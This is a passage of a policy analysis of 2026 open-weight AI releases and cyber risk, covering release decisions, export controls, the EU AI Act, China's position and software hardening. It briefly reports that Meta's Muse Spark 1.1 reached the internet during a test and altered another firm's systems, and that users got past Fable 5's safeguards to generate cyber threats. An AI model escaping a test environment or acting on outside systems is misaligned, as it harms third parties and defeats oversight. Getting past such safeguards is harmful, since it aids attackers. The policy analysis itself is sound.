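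Six weeks later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta said the model had received extra safety training and met the thresholds in the company's internal risk framework. At the same time, Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance as reasons.

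Of these cases, Muse Wonder comes closest to one in which a company that publishes weights decided to keep a particular model's weights private partly for security reasons. However, "performance" could mean many things, and a company also has commercial reasons to keep its best model private.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that the model runs on Apple desktop computers, although it has 816 billion weights. That weakens the argument that most attackers can't afford the equipment to run large models, so developers deciding whether to release a model should consider what it costs to run as well as what it can do.

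### The decisions compared

| Model | Tests before the decision | Decision | Stated reason | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | OpenAI's worst-case study in biology and cybersecurity | Publish the weights | Below High, and little ahead of other open models in biology | The study, METR's review and the weights, but not the thresholds |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's search for flaws in real software | Give access to selected defenders | Safeguards not ready for general use | Repaired flaws, hashes and AISI's network test |
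| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Preliminary cyber tests by UK AISI and CAISI | Publish the weights | None in the government assessment | The government results and the weights |
| Astra, August to September 2026 | OpenAI's internal tests | Release broadly, with full cyber abilities for a limited group | Critical cyber capabilities could not be ruled out | Mainly OpenAI's own statements |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Z.ai's benchmarks and checks with security partners | Publish the weights after 11 days | Time to strengthen controls | Benchmark methods and the weights, but no safety results |
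| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Meta's internal risk framework | Publish the weights | Met the framework's thresholds | The weights |
| Muse Wonder, autumn 2026 | Not specified in Wang's explanation | Keep the model closed | Security and performance | Meta's statement |

Anyone can test a model's weights once they are published, but by then it is too late to change the decision to publish. Outsiders learned the most before release about gpt-oss, because OpenAI let METR review its methods, and Kimi K3, because two governments tested it. In both cases, the developer still decided whether to publish.

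### Absolute capability or marginal risk

Developers mainly cited absolute capability when they restricted a model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what it could do to real software, and OpenAI restricted Astra because it might have crossed a fixed threshold. Comparisons with other models played a larger part in the decision to release gpt-oss. Brooks notes that OpenAI approved it partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out two days later.

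Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were both clear advances in cyber capability over the open-weight models already available. Z.ai treated GLM-5.3's advance as a reason for an 11-day delay, but both companies published their weights.

### How long defenders had

Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete attacks, so it is reasonable to treat GLM-5.3's release as the end of the head start that Anthropic gave defenders.

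| Defenders | Access announced | Days before GLM-5.3's weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | 7 April | 140 |
| About 150 further partners | 2 June | 84 |
| Z.ai's security partners | 14 August | 11 |
| Defenders with neither form of access | None | 0 |

Many of the first partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks, so they had more than 140 days. Later partners had fewer than 84 because they first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Defenders without early access also benefited when a partner fixed software they used, and from June they could use Fable 5 for whatever its safeguards allowed.

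Project Glasswing gave about 200 organisations access to the most advanced cyber tools. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, so at most one in a thousand had them through the project. It also expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 ten weeks later. This was only one company, but defenders who had planned on having six months would have been unprepared.

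### Competition and revenue

OpenAI and Meta each published a model while keeping a stronger one for paying customers or their own products. Z.ai and Moonshot published their flagship models. A company gives up less revenue and releases less capability by publishing its second-best model instead of its best, so that choice alone doesn't show whether money or safety mattered more.

According to heise online, OpenAI apparently published gpt-oss partly to compete with Chinese open models. This gave the company an interest in a favorable result from the worst-case study, though it does not make the study less accurate.

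The delay probably did Z.ai little commercial harm, because no other company could host GLM-5.3 until the weights came out, and users had to go through Z.ai. But Z.ai published the weights three days early, so it probably wasn't trying to prolong that advantage. KrASIA reports that Z.ai's shares fell 3.6 per cent on the day of the announcement, after rising more than 2,000 per cent between January and late June, though a one-day fall could have had many causes.

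A closed developer can limit a model to trusted customers and still earn money from it. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, but it charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after their free credits. Z.ai charged $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.3. Z.ai would face a harder choice if it ever concluded that a model was too dangerous to publish, because customers who chose the company for its open weights could move to a rival that still publishes them.

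## What governments can control

In all of these cases, the developer had the final say over whether to publish. A government can act before a developer trains a model, before it publishes the weights, while other companies host and distribute copies, and when people use the model. It can also help defend the software that attackers target.

| Where a state can act | Main measures by November 2026 | Do they reach open-weight models? | Limit once copies circulate |
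|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | US licences for advanced chips | Indirectly, by slowing Chinese developers | No effect on finished weights |
| Before publication | US voluntary review; EU AI Act | Reportedly not in the US; yes in the EU | Neither can recall a copy |
| Hosting and distribution | US export orders; police action against criminal services | Export rules largely exempt published weights | Users can move to hosts abroad or private machines |
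| Use | Criminal law; limits on government purchases; a possible US disclosure rule | Yes | Attackers ignore rules that lawful users follow |
| Defence of software | Official warnings; repair programmes, many of them run by companies | They help against attacks with any model | Organisations that install fixes late stay exposed |

### Chips and distillation

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent such chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule, tries to close this gap. Since the rule took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.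 Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exception to this requirement for American companies comes with reporting duties. Congress may go further. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the House has passed a bill on remote access and that senators want to review chip licences themselves.

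The rule treats open and closed models alike. It matters for open weights because Chinese companies have published the strongest open-weight models, and a shortage of chips could delay their next ones. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that export controls may delay the spread of capability but are unlikely to stop it when developers everywhere share and adapt published weights. Even a perfectly enforced chip ban would not stop a criminal group from using GLM-5.2, which is already published and can run on eight processors.

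US officials also want to stop distillation. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. But *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites Lambert and Dean Ball, who both doubt that distillation explains the Chinese models' progress. Ball works for OpenAI, which would benefit if people believed the accusation. If Lambert and Ball are right, stopping distillation would lengthen the capability lag by less than officials hope.

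*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile made its models' reasoning harder to copy, partly by preventing users from editing conversation history.

### Review before publication in the United States

The US government's first detailed response to open weights came in 2024, when NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks and build the capacity to act on them, rather than restrict the publication of weights at that time. This was reasonable given the evidence available then, two years before Claude Mythos Preview.

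In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of the most cyber-capable models. Companies could give national security agencies early access, but the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House settled the details in August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) reported that the plan would exempt open models, and Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) reported that the exemption covered open-weight models made by American companies.

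Outsiders can't check the exemption because the White House has not published the framework. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models the framework covers as unknown, and called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks it makes no sense to exempt a model from the review because its developer plans to publish the weights. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another firm's systems. At the time, Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. That plan alone would have exempted the newer model, although nobody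 could withdraw the published weights after a similar accident.

Reviewers can test what an open-weight model does after someone has removed its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to people who say that testing is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. This is his weakest argument, since a closed developer can monitor fine-tuning on its own service and stop it.

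CAISI has tested some open-weight models despite the exemption. It examined GLM-5.2 after its release and, with AISI, Kimi K3 shortly before its weights came out. But if the agencies have no power over a release, they can only warn people about what they find.

A mandatory American review could face a constitutional challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include speech protections anyway.

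### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to open-weight models. It requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties if the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model are public.

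The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, meaning risks serious enough to affect the whole European market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight per token. A model with 104 billion active weights, like Kimi K3, would therefore cross the line after about

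10²⁵ / (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 16 trillion tokens,

which is within the range that developers have reported for large models. Amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, however. A smaller model with intensive training in finding software flaws could stay below the line, although the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply whether or not the developers publish the weights. They don't need official approval before releasing a model.

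Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an open-weight model, withdrawal would remove only the official download. The Commission's powers are therefore most useful before publication, when a developer that wants European customers still has a reason to fix a problem.

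A developer with no business in Europe has less reason to cooperate. Özcan and colleagues compared Europe, the United States, China and Britain and found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to publish advanced models.

### China's position

The Chinese government has more direct power over the leading open-weight releases than the US government or the EU, because the developers, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are all Chinese. So far, its rules have targeted political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, cited in The Next Web. A model can comply with these rules and still be very good at breaking into networks.

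China has also had reasons to encourage publication. It presents AI as a global public good, and Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, has said that openness is necessary "right now for people to use our models". But in July 2026, Uren noted reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights. He doubted that the government would stay comfortable with companies giving away increasingly powerful models whose safeguards anyone could remove. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 a month later.

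If the Chinese government imposed such limits before models were published, they would probably delay the spread of cyber capability more than any American measure would. They would not affect existing copies, and American or European developers might release similar models instead. The Chinese government could also keep the best models for its own hackers, so foreign defenders would not necessarily be safer.

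### The order against Fable 5

The US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 tested whether a state can withdraw a closed model. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the Commerce Department acted on reports that users could get past Fable's safeguards and generate cybersecurity threats, and gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide.

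The state was able to withdraw the models quickly and restore them in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June that let named organisations use Mythos 5 again. DW reported that the Commerce Department dropped the remaining controls a few days later, after Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. No government could make such an agreement over published weights, because no company could carry out its side.

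The order was less successful at keeping the capability from attackers. Security experts wrote to the government that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and the open-weight Kimi 2.7 had comparable abilities, and called the controls a unilateral disarmament of Western defenders (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). The comparison is generous to Kimi 2.7, since later tests put even Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models, but many attacks don't need the best model. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that the reversal showed how hard such a restriction is to sustain while people can get similar capabilities elsewhere.

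The review process was also limited. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

### How export law treats published weights

It is unclear whether the Fable order was legal. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but only if the company releases the technology. Fable users send questions and get answers, but never see the weights. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside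 these rules, and had written in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

The department could reply that users might extract the model's abilities through distillation. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude a program's machine-readable form, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. A company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew it.

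Handing over a model's weights would much more clearly count as a release than giving access to a closed model. But partly to protect the free exchange of information, section 734.7 of the export regulations exempts software that its owner has made widely available. Export law therefore clearly applies to weights that a developer keeps private, may apply to access to a closed model, and hardly applies to weights that anyone can download.

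The Biden administration kept this distinction when it wrote a rule specifically for weights in January 2025. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule did not control open-weight models, but required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, which no one had enforced, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

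Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Under current rules, the strongest seem to be the supply of chips and the transfer of unpublished weights, both of which come before publication. A government that wanted to use export law against a dangerous open-weight release would therefore have to act while the weights were still private, and could do so only if the developer was within its reach.

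### Download sites, cloud companies and criminal hosts

After a model's weights are published, a state can still pressure the companies that store and run copies. MacCarthy proposes a ban on models that fail a safety assessment. He rejects the objection that only law-abiding people would obey it, because most users get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law applies to all these companies. He compares the ban to gun control, which reduces harm without removing every gun.

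Such a ban would work better for large models like Kimi K3 than for small ones, because most people can run large models only in a commercial data centre. An attacker can still use a foreign service. The hacker in Zhuhai whose campaign Unit 42 uncovered used DeepSeek's own service in China, which an American ban on hosting would not have covered.

MacCarthy accepts that foreign hosts are the main difficulty. He wants the United States to cooperate with China on dangerous models, as the two countries' police already do against online scam centres. He also wants the United States to make safety testing a condition of selling any model in the American market. Z.ai and Moonshot might accept that condition to keep their American customers, but it would give no leverage over a developer that did not want American customers.

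Dealing with hosts that openly serve criminals is a job for the police, who have had mixed results. Uren describes Operation Endgame, an international campaign that has shut down many criminal services since 2024. The operators of the malware service Bumblebee were back within five months, and those of SystemBC within three. But criminals had to spend time and money rebuilding, and they became warier of one another. Police could do the same to a black market in hosted open-weight models, if one develops as Saxe expects, but the operators could load the same weights onto new machines.

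### Bans, disclosure and government purchases

The most drastic measure under discussion in July 2026 was to cut American companies off from Chinese open-weight models. In 2025, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says would have effectively blocked American access without a licence. The list formally restricts what people may send to a listed company, so it's less clear how it would stop an American firm from using weights that others had already copied.

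Uren wrote that month that the administration "seems certain" to list some Chinese companies. It had not done so by 20 November, when AsiaOne published a Reuters report, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), on a much milder proposal to make companies say on their websites that they use Chinese models. It would affect companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. Officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the proposal was gaining support.

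Government agencies can also refuse to use the models. A defence bill in December 2025 ordered DeepSeek's models removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days, according to Lawfare. But the government has not been consistent. Reuters found in September 2026 that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

These measures may be sensible if the worry is that American companies will come to depend on Chinese suppliers, or that the models contain hidden weaknesses. They do almost nothing to stop attackers, who will ignore them. A full ban would also hurt some defenders, such as Hugging Face, which relied on GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. It would be expensive for ordinary businesses too. The three most popular models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. Brookings' *Why Open Weight Models Are Crucial for American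 AI Leadership* adds that bans invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate.

Criminal law reaches attackers more directly, because breaking into a computer is a crime whichever model someone uses. But prosecution can be slow. In July 2026, a British court sentenced two members of Scattered Spider, a group of young English-speaking hackers, to five and a half years each in prison, almost two years after they attacked London's transport network. States also seldom hand over hackers who work for them, and attackers who run a private copy of an open-weight model leave investigators fewer records than those who use a closed model.

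### Hardening systems first

If little can stop the spread of capable models, a government might do better to make software harder to attack. Uren draws this conclusion from the Five Eyes agencies' warning of June 2026. He argues that:

1. Ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model, and people can already run good enough models on their own machines.
2. Stricter safeguards on closed models would not help much, because nobody can tell authorised security work from a crime without knowing what the user intends.
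3. Governments should therefore prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk.
4. They should worry less about safeguards and export bans, and more about security in government and private systems.

He calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". The main advantage of his approach is that a repaired flaw stays repaired regardless of what anyone publishes, and the repair protects against attackers whether they use open models, closed models or none.

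But hardening takes time, and Uren himself calls it "a heavy lift". In July the developers of Linux, which runs most servers, disclosed 442 flaws in three days. AI tools had probably found many of them. Every administrator then had to install the fixes before attackers could study them. The Five Eyes agencies can urge a hospital to hurry, but a hospital with two security staff may not be able to. A new open-weight model released during such a wave gives attackers a better tool when the most published fixes are not yet installed.

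This is the main reason to combine hardening with rules on release. The formula in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* shows how the two interact. The table gives the chance that defenders finish hardening before attackers find a substitute for a withheld model, using the paper's illustrative average of 12.6 months for attackers to find one.

| Defenders' average time to put protection in place | 3-month head start | 6-month head start | 12-month head start |
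|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 42% | 60% | 70% |
| 2.4 months | 65% | 80% | 84% |

Defenders who work twice as fast do better with three months than slower defenders do with six, which supports Uren's priorities. But in both rows a longer head start helps, and with no head start the chance would be zero. Each extra month also helps less than the one before, so by these figures a short delay with a lot of repair work is better than a long delay with little.

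Uren's view that the battle is unwinnable is strongest for models that are already public. It is weaker for future models, because he suspected in his own July article that frequent releases of highly capable open-weight models were coming to an end. If Beijing or the developers do slow these releases, governments will have some of the time they need to harden systems. They could use it to pay for repairs to widely used open-source programs and to help hospitals and small councils install fixes within days instead of months.
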